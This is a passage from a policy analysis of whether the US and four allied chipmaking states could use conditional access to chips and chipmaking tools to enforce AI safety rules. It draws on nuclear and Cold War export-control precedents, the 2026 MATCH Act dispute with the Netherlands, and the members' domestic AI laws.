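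The UAE is the best evidence that access to chips can persuade a country to change its behaviour. It gave up business with China, accepted outside supervision and waited a long time for the chips. The published terms cover security and reporting, which are the easiest conditions for a club to check, but not testing AI models or keeping them under control. A further requirement to let outsiders test large models would probably be easier for the UAE to accept than cutting its ties with Chinese companies was.

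However, the same leverage can secure only a limited set of concessions. Suppose a Gulf state expects to lose 80 units by refusing and 60 by meeting Washington's existing demands for investment and strategic alignment. It would then refuse the whole package if a safety condition added a net loss of more than 20.

Washington seems inclined to ask for more alignment. Pax Silica, the American-led agreement on chip supply chains, had grown to 24 signatories by September 2026, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Under a draft State Department letter that Reuters reported in August, signatories could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The likely target is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan has joined both that organization and Pax Silica.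 Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter. A safety club that made the same demand would put off states willing to adopt safety rules but unwilling to choose between the United States and China.

India has given up much less than the Gulf states. It has many chip designers but no factory for advanced chips. The AI Diffusion Rule would have capped its purchases but never took effect, and most sales of AI chips to India needed no licence under the older rules. India is also not among the five countries that BIS added to its licensing list in November 2026, which The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) summarises. India signed the Pax Silica declaration in February 2026, but it has not accepted terms like G42's for its chips. Any safety condition would restrict access that India already has, and the members would have to be willing to quarrel with a large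 democracy that they want on their side against China.

Compliance has not always protected smaller states from new restrictions. Singapore was an early signatory of Pax Silica, but in November 2026 BIS imposed a licence requirement on advanced chips going there, along with Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because of the risk of diversion. Brookings also cites an American directive from June 2026 that required the developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everybody until Washington lifted the controls. Brookings concludes that middle powers should stockpile chips and develop alternatives. States that do so will have less to lose by refusing the next condition.

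Few of these states train frontier models, so their compliance would not directly remove much danger. It would matter more for its effect on China. Chinese companies can use data centres in South-East Asia and the Gulf to rent chips they can't import, and a club that set conditions for the host states could reduce how much of its lost access China can replace.

### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

The closest precedent for a chip club is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members export nuclear materials and technology. They began to meet after India tested a nuclear explosive in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. At first the group's rules required inspections only of the exported items. In 1992 it began to require every buyer, apart from the five recognised nuclear powers, to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect all its nuclear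 activities, including those at facilities it had built without help.

Most states complied easily because they had already accepted such inspections by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They did not want nuclear weapons, so they gave up almost nothing by meeting the condition. The harder cases are the few states that had not ruled out building them.

Argentina and Brazil come closest to a success for supplier pressure. Suppliers had refused to sell them sensitive technology, and both had developed their own ways to enrich uranium. In 1991 they agreed to full inspections. West Germany, which supplied both countries, had announced a year earlier that it would require such inspections, which must have helped. But both countries had recently returned to civilian rule and ended their nuclear rivalry, and that probably mattered more. South Africa had also built its own enrichment plant, which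 it began several years before the United States stopped supplying it with reactor fuel in the mid-1970s. It made six bombs, dismantled them as apartheid was ending, and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, before suppliers adopted their joint rule requiring full inspections.

India, Pakistan and Israel never complied. Pakistan enriched uranium using centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands. It later bought power reactors from China, which joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004 but said its older contracts still allowed the sales. India built its own reactors but had too little uranium for them, and by 2008 they were running at about half capacity. It accepted this rather than open its weapons programme to inspectors.

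In September 2008 the group exempted India from the condition because the United States, which wanted India as a partner, urged it to. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand objected, and any of them could have blocked the exemption because the group decides by consensus, but they eventually gave way. India promised to open 14 of its 22 reactors, including some still under construction, to inspection and to continue its pause in nuclear tests. It kept its military facilities closed to inspectors and began to receive foreign uranium.

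India went without normal nuclear trade for 34 years, then got most of what it wanted because it had become more important to the leading supplier. China and India could expect the same from a chip club. The 2008 deal did give the members something, because it let inspectors into reactors they had never seen. But a similar compromise on AI would cover commercial data centres and leave out military ones.

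The comparison may be too pessimistic in one respect, because a country without imported reactors can burn coal, while a country without advanced chips has no such substitute. If AI becomes as valuable as its developers expect, v would be far higher than it ever was for nuclear fuel. China, like the other recognised nuclear powers, was also exempt from the group's condition from the start, so the group never tried it on a great power.

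### China as a founder

If leverage over China is this uncertain, the five could invite it to help write the rules instead. Thomas Greminger, director of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, makes a general case for doing so in his opinion article *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026). He notes that Xi called for measures to prevent AI risks in July 2026, and that rival states have cooperated before to limit nuclear proliferation and protect the ozone layer. He supports a compact with shared definitions of extreme risk, minimum safeguards and joint responses. The compact has no obvious penalty for a state that breaks its commitments, which was also the weakness of the Kyoto Protocol.

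A stronger argument is that reciprocal limits enforce themselves without relying on chips. Suppose a limit on training would leave China a net 35 units worse off, but an equal limit on American developers would be worth 50 to it, because it would lower the risk of catastrophe and keep China from falling behind. China is then 15 better off if both countries accept the limit than if neither does. If China cheated and got caught, the American limit would end and China would lose the 50. It therefore has reason to comply as long as inspectors would catch cheating at least 70 per cent of the time. Smuggled and home-made chips affect this calculation only by making cheating easier to hide.

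Reciprocity also makes inspections less humiliating. Under the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors stay permanently at certain missile facilities and check every vehicle large enough to carry a banned item. Neither superpower would have accepted this as a condition of buying something. Quarrels about other matters could still disrupt the arrangement. In 2023 Russia suspended New START, a successor treaty, citing Western support for Ukraine, although both countries said they would keep to the limits on warheads.

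Making China a founder would require concessions. China would want a veto, and vetoes have caused trouble in similar bodies. Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia blocked updates to the control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which countries coordinate exports of arms and dual-use goods. China has used the consensus rule in the Nuclear Suppliers Group to keep India out. The five would also have to stop withholding chips merely to hold China back, since China would hardly help run a club that was still trying to weaken it. And the United States would have to limit its own developers as strictly as it wanted China to limit its companies, because otherwise China would have nothing to reciprocate.

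The best way to get outsiders to comply probably depends on what the five members ask for. China might register its clusters or test its models in return for chips, if the members offered the exchange in small steps and kept their promises for a few years. But China would lose far more from a limit on training than the members could credibly threaten to take away or offer in return, so only an equal American limit is likely to persuade it.

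## Whether the five would act together

A club's threats work only if no member keeps selling what the others withhold. Beijing knows this and warns governments one at a time. When the Netherlands moved closer to American policy, China's ambassador in The Hague said that China "won't just swallow this", according to CSIS. The five have cooperated on chip controls since 2023, but Washington has applied most of the pressure. By December 2026, it was in an open dispute with the Dutch government over how far allies must follow.

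### What each member would lose

Most of the Netherlands' losses would come through one company, ASML. Chinese customers accounted for 29.1 per cent of its sales in 2025, or about €9.5 billion, according to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which cites ASML's annual report. Some press reports give 33 per cent, which probably counts only new machines, not servicing. ASML expects the share to fall to about 20 per cent in 2026.

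ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has estimated that a complete ban on servicing in China could cut revenue by 14 to 15 per cent and operating income by 16 to 17 per cent, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). That seems high for servicing alone, which brought in only a quarter of ASML's worldwide sales in 2025. The estimate may include lost sales of new machines, which Chinese factories might stop buying if nobody could maintain them.

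Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest toolmaker, earned more than 40 per cent of its revenue in China in the year to March 2024. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reports that Tokyo Electron and the American company Applied Materials still depend on China more than ASML does. Washington's policy therefore costs American toolmakers money too. It costs Nvidia less than it used to, since Nvidia has already told investors to expect no revenue from China.

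Samsung and SK Hynix would lose little by refusing to sell high-bandwidth memory to China, because Nvidia and its competitors buy nearly all that they can make. A strict ban on sending chipmaking tools to China would hurt them much more, because both companies make a large part of their ordinary memory there, Samsung in Xi'an and SK Hynix in Wuxi and Dalian. Washington gave these factories an open-ended exemption from its tool controls in 2023, withdrew it in 2025, and replaced it with approvals for one year at a time. South Korea can therefore restrict high-bandwidth memory with little loss, and Washington can put pressure on it to cooperate by threatening to withhold the yearly approvals.

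Taiwan has the least to lose. TSMC earned 11 per cent of its revenue from customers in China in 2024, and while AI chips are scarce it could probably sell most of that capacity to other customers. Taiwan also has the strongest reason to keep advanced chips from the Chinese armed forces.

The sales figures overstate these losses, because chipmakers in other countries would build some of the factories that China could not. But each member has to compare its loss with its own share of the benefit, which may be tiny. Suppose the lower risk from a working club were worth €30 billion a year to the five, shared in proportion to population. The Netherlands, with about 3 per cent of the five's people, would get roughly €1 billion. If ASML's lost profits cost the Dutch economy €2 billion a year, the Netherlands would be better off outside the club, even though the club is well worth having for the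 five as a whole.

The other four, with €29 billion between them, could easily make up the difference. Economists who study climate treaties have long considered such payments, but the five have no arrangement for them.

### How backfilling rewards a member that leaves

Suppose China spends $10 billion a year on one kind of tool, buying $6 billion from American companies, $3 billion from Japanese ones and $1 billion from Dutch ones. If all three governments stop sales, Japanese companies lose $3 billion a year. If only the United States and the Netherlands stop, Japanese companies could in time replace the lost supply and sell up to $10 billion a year. The American and Dutch bans could therefore more than triple what Japan gains by staying out.

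A climate club's tariffs make staying outside more expensive as the club grows. An embargo makes it more profitable.

The trade figures after October 2022, when the United States introduced its controls, fit this pattern at first sight. Chinese imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023, according to a Financial Times analysis that CSIS cites, and most came from the Netherlands and Japan. China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 per cent in 2022 to 40 per cent in 2024, according to Hindustan Times.

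But much of this was not backfilling. No American company makes lithography machines like ASML's, so ASML had no American sales to take. China was stockpiling before Dutch and Japanese controls took effect, and buying for its many factories that make older chips. ASML also said it was filling Chinese orders left over from earlier years. Hindustan Times reports an estimate that Chinese factories now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023.

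Backfilling in the strict sense is more likely in etching and deposition, where Tokyo Electron competes directly with Lam Research and Applied Materials. American toolmakers have complained about it for years, and the House committee responded in its version of the MATCH Act, which forbids officials to grant an ally extra time if this would harm American companies' technological lead over allied ones.

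### What the allies have agreed to so far

The Dutch government first kept an advanced machine out of China in 2019. ASML had a Chinese buyer for an EUV machine, but the machine contained too little American technology for Washington to block the sale directly. Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion newsletter that opposes the act, recounts that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the sale with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte. The Dutch saw an American intelligence assessment, and the export licence lapsed.

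After October 2022, the United States wanted much broader controls, and it reached a deal with the Dutch and Japanese governments in early 2023. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. The Netherlands did the same for its more advanced immersion DUV machines in September.

The Netherlands and Japan agreed to weaker controls than Washington had imposed on its own companies. Kevin Wolf, a former US official in charge of export controls, told a Senate committee in February 2023 that Dutch and Japanese citizens could still help Chinese factories make advanced chips. He also said that neither government would single out Chinese companies, as the US Entity List does, or restrict goods used to make chipmaking tools in China. According to CSIS, Japan reportedly did not refuse licences by default.

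In October 2023 Washington closed one gap itself by extending its own license requirement to two older ASML machines, the 1970i and the 1980i, when they were going to advanced Chinese factories. In September 2024 the Dutch government began requiring licenses for both models, so ASML applied to The Hague instead. The Dutch added some measuring and inspection machines in April 2025. Amuse on X treats this as proof that presidents can get allies to align their export controls without a new law. The Dutch did align theirs, but only after American officials had begun deciding whether Dutch goods could be exported, and nearly two years after the first American controls.

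South Korea has moved more slowly, at least in public. In December 2024 the United States extended its foreign direct product rule to South Korean chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory. It offered a possible exemption if Seoul introduced equivalent controls. The Netherlands and Japan were already exempt from the rule on equipment. Taiwan went further than the Netherlands or Japan against named companies in June 2025, when it added Huawei and SMIC to its list of foreign firms that need a licence to buy controlled Taiwanese goods.

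The United States meanwhile became less consistent. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* notes that Washington made no substantive update to its controls on chips and chipmaking equipment for at least a year after December 2024, and considered loosening them. Dutch and German critics of the American position note that Nvidia could still sell advanced chips to China while Congress was trying to stop ASML from selling the machines to make them.

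### What allied laws allow

The allies could have controlled more exports than they did. CSIS compared their legal powers in early 2025 and found that all of them can require licences for chips and chipmaking machines that no international list covers. For most other purposes, their powers are much narrower than those of the United States.

| Power | United States | Netherlands | Japan, South Korea and Taiwan |
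|---|---|---|---|
| License goods outside the international lists | Yes | Yes, for public security or human rights | Yes |
| Restrict sales to named companies | Yes, through the Entity List | No, except through sanctions | Yes, but on narrower grounds |
| Restrict any goods bound for a particular use | Weapons, and advanced chip production in China | Mainly weapons and military uses | Weapons and military uses |
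| Restrict services by citizens | Weapons, and advanced chip production in China | Weapons of mass destruction | Weapons of mass destruction under export law; South Korea and Taiwan limit help to China's chip industry by other means |
| Control goods made abroad | Yes, through the foreign direct product rule | No | No real equivalent |

Licensing new chips and machines covers most of what a club would need to withhold. The most important gap is servicing, because a government that can license a machine may have no power over an engineer who repairs it with uncontrolled parts. Several member states would probably need new laws before a club could threaten to withhold servicing.

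Companies can also avoid controls on listed goods by moving production abroad. In 2019 Japan began to require individual licences for exports of hydrogen fluoride, fluorinated polyimide and related chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. According to a World Bank analysis cited by CSIS, Japanese companies legally moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries, which largely defeated the purpose of the controls. The episode is also a bad sign for unity among the five, because one of them used chip materials against another during a quarrel over compensation for wartime forced labour.

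The international arrangements offer little help. The Wassenaar Arrangement decides by consensus, and its 42 members include Russia. CSIS estimates that adding a new item to its control lists can take up to three years. Its founding document also forbids members to direct the arrangement against any state. A safety condition that applied to every buyer would fit that rule better than a ban on sales to China, but Russia could still block it.

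### Taiwan's place in a club

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced processors, but it cannot easily sign an agreement about them. None of the other four recognises it as a state, and Beijing objects when Taiwan tries to join organisations of states. Taiwan belongs to the World Trade Organization as a separate customs territory, but not to the United Nations or the Wassenaar Arrangement.

Governments usually work around this through bilateral deals between unofficial offices. The trade agreement between the United States and Taiwan gives Taiwan better access to the American market, and Article 5.2 requires Taiwan to write the American foreign direct product rule into its own export law, according to Just Security. A club could leave Taiwan out of its treaty and let it adopt the same rules on its own, as Taiwan already does with nuclear inspections.

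Taiwan would probably keep such a promise, because it depends on American weapons and fears a Chinese attack. But it would have no vote on rules that apply mainly to its largest company, and no formal way to object if the others relaxed them. This lack of influence would matter most if the club offered chips to China in return for safer AI, because Taiwan would then be making processors for the country most likely to attack it, on terms that other governments had negotiated.

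### The MATCH Act

The dispute over the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act is the best available test of how the five behave when they disagree. Members of both parties introduced the bill in the House and Senate in April 2026. As introduced, it would have banned sales of DUV lithography machines to all of China, named five Chinese chip companies for further restrictions, and given allies 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

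The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 36 votes to 8. In the committee's text, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, American officials first have 90 days to list the chokepoint machines and the Chinese factories that make advanced chips. They must immediately start asking allies to control sales of the listed machines to all of China, refuse licences by default for any controllable goods going to the listed factories, and require a licence for servicing at those factories.

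After 240 days, officials must either certify that every allied supplier has complied or name those that have not. The Commerce Department must then impose American controls on the machines that the named allies export. Suggested methods in the text include restricting what allied companies may do with essential American components. The text also makes a foreign machine controllable if it contains any controlled American content.

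The deadline depends on the version of the bill. The House text allows one extension of up to 60 days for an ally that is taking concrete steps. The Senate version keeps the 150 days and allows up to 90 more (Zhang 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*). The Senate version requires American controls only if officials conclude that diplomacy has been exhausted and that waiting would materially harm national security. It also requires them to deny licences for repairs, software updates and other technical services at the listed factories.

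The bill uses conditional access against allies, giving each one a condition, a deadline and a penalty it can escape by complying. However, under the House text, officials "may" lift the American controls once an ally has complied, but "shall" reimpose them within 60 days if the ally later weakens its rules. The Dutch government therefore faces a firm threat but has a much weaker promise of relief, a combination that makes outsiders doubt a club.

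Dutch ministers began lobbying against the bill early. By June they had visited Washington twice in a short period, and the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, came away irritated, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). In November the government formally rejected the bill. The foreign ministry called the bill's reach into Dutch territory "unacceptable" and said it preferred to decide on licences case by case.

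On 25 November the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing that his government was working to stop the bill. He and his Chinese counterpart also agreed to a joint declaration reaffirming consultations on export controls. A minister from one of the five was thus criticising another member's controls in the capital of China, the country they were meant to restrain. This is the kind of division the Chinese government hopes for.

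The European Union sided with the Netherlands five days later. Its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said the EU shared the goal of preventing the misuse of advanced technology, but that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". He and several ministers raised their objections with the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer. Greer agreed to keep talking but stressed that the initiative came from Congress, according to UA.News' *EU backs Netherlands in ASML dispute with US*. France and Ireland supported the Dutch, while Poland's deputy minister urged both sides to cooperate on China instead of threatening each other.

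On 2 December the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" and objected that it was unilateral, as Reuters' *Dutch PM calls proposed US curbs on chipmaking exports to China* (2026) reports. He plans to raise it with the American side at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

That may be too late. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the bill in the annual defence package, which was the last approval it needed from congressional leaders. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Congress has passed the defence package every year for half a century. The negotiators had not released the final text by 4 December. According to people familiar with it, they softened the part on servicing, so that companies such as ASML would need American permission to maintain restricted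 machines but would not be banned from doing so.

The Dutch government objects both to the potential loss of sales and to Congress making the decision, and a safety club would have to answer both objections. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk, which looks like an upper limit, since it is close to ASML's entire Chinese revenue in 2025. The Dutch government might have accepted the same controls in a negotiation, but it can hardly be seen to accept them because Congress set a deadline.

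China has made the second complaint more serious. In April 2026 it issued regulations that allow it to forbid companies operating in China from obeying foreign controls it considers improper. ASML could therefore break Chinese law by following American law. Just Security argues that allies could avoid this by adopting the controls themselves, since the American rule would no longer apply to them. This would remove the legal conflict, but China might still retaliate, because it protested when the Netherlands adopted its own controls in 2023.

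### Consent and compulsion

Pax Silica, the American-led agreement on chip supply chains, shows how far governments will go without pressure. It attracted 24 signatories within a year, partly because its declaration is not binding. Barrett's work on environmental treaties predicts this, since an agreement that attracts many members without penalties usually requires little of them. Nothing in the declaration would stop a signatory from selling what another had agreed to withhold.

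The Semiconductor Technology Resilience, Integrity, and Defense Enhancement (STRIDE) Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee also advanced in April, would make consent more organised by requiring the State Department to work out shared objectives with allies and align their controls. Just Security, which supports both bills, describes STRIDE as the carrot and MATCH as the stick. STRIDE would extend the talks to chip design software, skilled workers and materials such as photoresists, where Japan is strong and American controls have gaps.

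STRIDE alone offers allies little beyond a role in decision-making. Just Security suggests combining it with trade agreements like Taiwan's, which would give allies something in return for lost sales. Under the House text of the MATCH Act, officials would report on what further incentives allies might need, but the text provides none. Congressional leaders cleared three chip measures for the defence package, including MATCH but not STRIDE.

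Compulsion works faster because the United States can apply it directly to companies. ASML builds light sources for its machines in California and sells to American chipmakers, so it could not easily defy a US order even if the Dutch government wanted it to. After the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, the EU forbade European companies to comply with the renewed American sanctions. Most large European companies left Iran anyway, because they valued the American market more than the Iranian one.

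The MATCH Act would therefore probably stop most of the sales it covers, at least for some years. It might also give allied companies a reason to redesign their machines without American parts, and allied governments a reason to enforce the rules half-heartedly. CSIS stresses that enforcement depends on willingness as well as legal authority. Washington cannot inspect every Dutch spare part or follow every Japanese engineer, so it would still need help from the governments it had overruled.

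Compulsion also makes the club only as durable as American policy. A state that joined to avoid a penalty, rather than because it wanted the controls, would have no reason to keep them if Washington lost interest. The four allies have seen American policy on Nvidia's chips change several times since 2025.

### CoCom

The five have a fairly close precedent in the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). The United States and its allies, 17 countries by the end, used it from about 1950 to 1994 to keep arms and advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. Members agreed by consensus, without a treaty, on lists of goods to control and reviewed the lists periodically. Each government issued its own licences.

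Washington backed CoCom with the Battle Act of 1951, which allowed it to end military and economic aid to any country that sold controlled goods to the Soviet bloc. Losing that aid would have hurt a Europe still recovering from the war, but presidents used the act's exceptions to keep helping allies that had broken the rules. Cutting them off would have weakened the American side against the Soviet Union. A chip club would have the same difficulty, because Washington cannot ruin ASML or TSMC without damaging its own chip supply.

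CoCom's members openly broke rules they thought were unreasonable. During the Korean War, CoCom adopted stricter controls on China than on the Soviet Union. Britain, which wanted the trade, dropped the extra controls in 1957, and most other members soon followed. The United States kept its embargo on China until 1971. But CoCom survived, because its members still agreed on the narrower list of goods with clear military value.

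The closest parallel to the MATCH Act came in 1982, when the Reagan administration tried to stop a gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe by extending American controls to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies using American technology under licence. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy told their companies to honour the contracts. Reagan lifted the sanctions within five months, after the allies had agreed to study tighter controls. The United States has more leverage over chipmaking than it had over pipeline equipment, so the Dutch may be less able to resist than those allies were.

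Secret cheating was harder to deal with. Between 1982 and 1984, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. The Norwegian company Kongsberg supplied the control systems. The sellers misdescribed the machines to get export licences, and the case became public only in 1987, after an insider had reported it. The US Congress punished both companies, and Japan tightened its export law.

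Cheating in a chip club might be discovered sooner, because there are far fewer lithography machines than machine tools and ASML has to service them. Spare parts and technical advice would be easier to hide.

CoCom ended soon after the Soviet Union did. Its members had stayed together for more than 40 years, despite their quarrels, because they feared the same enemy and relied on American protection. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American protection today and have reason to fear China. The Netherlands relies on it against Russia rather than China, which is far away and a large customer.

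### How a safety aim would change the members' choice

A safety aim would answer several of the Dutch and European objections. Šefčovič accepts the goal of preventing the misuse of dangerous technology, and EU law already lets member states control exports for public security. An AI system that could help someone make a biological weapon is at least as clear a public security concern as a Chinese factory making ordinary phone chips. The members could also apply a safety condition to every buyer, so they would not have to choose openly between Washington and Beijing.

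Conditional access could also be cheaper than denial, because ASML would lose its restricted Chinese sales only if China refused the terms, instead of losing them for good whatever China did. If, for example, those sales were worth €5 billion a year and China had a 40 per cent chance of complying, ASML's expected annual loss would fall from €5 billion to €3 billion. The Netherlands would also have a reason to help the offer succeed, since a Chinese agreement would reopen the market.

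The same incentive would divide the members when they judged compliance. A ban on EUV machines needs little interpretation, but the members of a safety club would have to decide whether a late report or a refused inspection was serious enough to stop sales. The Dutch government would be inclined to forgive such lapses, while Washington might be inclined to treat them as violations. The club would rarely punish anyone if every member could veto stopping sales, but if every member could veto resuming them, outsiders would expect to lose access even when they complied. The members could reduce the problem by letting an independent body report on the facts and agreeing in advance which findings would stop sales.

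Safety is also a weaker motive than military rivalry for the states that have done most to maintain the controls. Many American legislators support the MATCH Act because it would weaken China, and would oppose any agreement that let China buy better machines after passing an inspection. Taiwan and Japan would worry that a Chinese AI programme could be safe and still help the Chinese armed forces. A safety condition could therefore make the Netherlands more willing to cooperate but alienate some of the club's strongest supporters.

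The five would probably find it easiest to agree on a mixed policy. They would deny China the most advanced machines for military reasons, as they do now with EUV, and attach safety conditions to other sales, especially of chips to states that are neither rivals nor close allies. This would cost ASML and Tokyo Electron almost nothing more than the existing controls do. But it would leave the club with less to offer China, the outsider whose AI matters most.

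The MATCH Act could write that limit into law. In the House version, an ally has to presumptively deny exports to the listed Chinese factories, whatever China does about AI safety, or face American controls on its own exports. The act would expire after five years. Until then, members that wanted to offer China those machines in return for safer AI would have to persuade Congress to change the law.

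## Whether the members would accept the safety rules themselves

If the American government refused to restrain its own developers, the club would leave much of the danger unaddressed, because most of the leading AI companies are American. According to South Korean government figures cited by Brookings, the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, China 35 and South Korea eight.

Suppose ten developers are near the frontier, six of them American. Each has a 2 per cent chance a year of causing a catastrophe unless it follows the club's rules, which remove the danger. Without rules, the yearly risk of a catastrophe is 18 per cent. Applying the rules only to the four foreign developers would cut it to 11 per cent, while applying them only to the six American ones would cut it to 8 per cent.

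An American exemption would also give outsiders a reason to refuse. If American companies took no precautions, China would gain less safety from its own (b falls in the compliance condition) and would fall further behind by taking them (d rises). The club would also require more of outsiders than of its most powerful member, whereas Iverson's climate club required less of outsiders than of members.

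### American rules

The main US federal arrangement is voluntary. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's name for AI. The accord is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies promise to monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers during training and use, and to prevent them from hacking into other systems. An internal team checks these controls, an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again, and a committee of the board receives both reports.

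Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no single testing method and appoints no common auditor. One company could therefore pass a much easier test than another. The members could hardly make the accord a condition for selling chips to outsiders, because Chinese companies could sign it too, choose their own auditors and claim access to the chips.

Some American states have passed AI safety laws. California's, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that use more than 10^26 calculations to train a model. The largest of them must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. All of these developers must report serious safety incidents to the state, and the largest face fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's similar law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

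But California cannot sign a treaty, and Washington has been trying to override state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), none of the main federal attempts since then has been a statute. These attempts can still have an effect. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on suits by xAI and the Justice Department.

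Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law by early December (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would cover only developers training models with more than 10^26 calculations (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The original bill would have barred states from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it so that stronger state laws would survive.

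Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, add that her version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and take control in January. To override a Trump veto of the bill, they would need up to 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. He may not veto it, because he said after the election that he was willing to work with Democrats on safeguards. A federal law on testing and reporting is possible in 2027, but American voters and legislators would be responsible for it, not the Dutch or Japanese governments.

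### Rules in the other four

The Netherlands applies the EU AI Act, the strictest AI law in any of the five states. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must then test the model for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

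The Act already binds American companies that sell in Europe. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, doubts that this will last. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he expects developers to enlist the American government against rules they find too burdensome. He also questions how much the Act adds to California's law, although he considers the safety chapter of the Act's code of practice effective.

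South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since January 2026. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 calculations must assess and reduce the risks throughout a model's life and give the results to the science ministry. The highest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the ministry has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Even the highest fine would be negligible for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run.

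Under Japan's 2025 AI law, companies should cooperate with government policy. Officials can investigate and give advice, but the law has no penalties. Taiwan's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, sets principles and requires government agencies to develop a way to classify risks. It does not yet require developers to test anything.

| Member | Main rule | Largest fine | What could serve as a common condition |
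|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | White House accord | None | Outside audits, though each company chooses its auditor |
| United States (California) | Frontier AI law | $1 million per violation | Published safety plans, incident reports |
| Netherlands | EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | About $20,000 | Risk assessments filed with the government |
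| Japan | AI promotion law | None | Nothing binding |
| Taiwan | AI Basic Act | None | Nothing yet |

### A condition all five could meet

The laws of the EU, South Korea and California overlap enough to suggest a common condition for membership. A state would need a law requiring anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 calculations to test it for dangerous capabilities, report serious incidents to a public authority and let an independent auditor check both. The Californian and South Korean rules and the FRONTIER bill all use the 10^26 threshold. The EU's threshold is lower, so its law also covers these models.

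Japan and Taiwan would need new laws, but these would be a small burden because they have few if any developers of that size. South Korea would need larger fines and outside audits. The United States would have the most to do, because California's law does not cover every American developer and the federal government could still override it.

The condition would not cover military AI, which the EU and South Korean laws exclude. It would also not cover some models that a company uses only internally, since the EU Act mainly applies to models on the European market.

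Governments have begun to agree on parts of such a condition, but only as promises. The signatories of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 9 November 2026) acknowledge that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Japan and the Netherlands were among the first governments to endorse it, alongside Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft (Global News, *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*). The signatories plan a public collection of risk assessments in a standard format, which would make it much easier to compare different countries' tests.

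The developers also commit to providing ways to interrupt their models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The French announcement included no timetable or sanctions. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said afterwards that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, so even the signatories may not want a single rule.

### What the four could withhold from the United States

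The other four could together do the American AI industry enormous harm. If TSMC stopped making AI chips for American designers, deliveries would stop about four months later, judging by Epoch AI's estimate of how long the remaining production steps take.

Suppose the United States would lose 500 units a year if the four cut off all their chipmaking supplies, could replace 20 per cent of those supplies, and would suffer a net loss of 100 by accepting the club's rules. By the compliance condition, it would accept if it saw at least a 25 per cent chance that the four would carry out the threat. Washington probably puts the chance far lower, because each of the four relies on the United States for something it cannot easily replace.

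| Member | What it could withhold | What the United States could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | EUV machines and servicing | American parts for ASML's machines, including light sources |
| Japan | Photoresists and coating tools | Military protection, AI chips |
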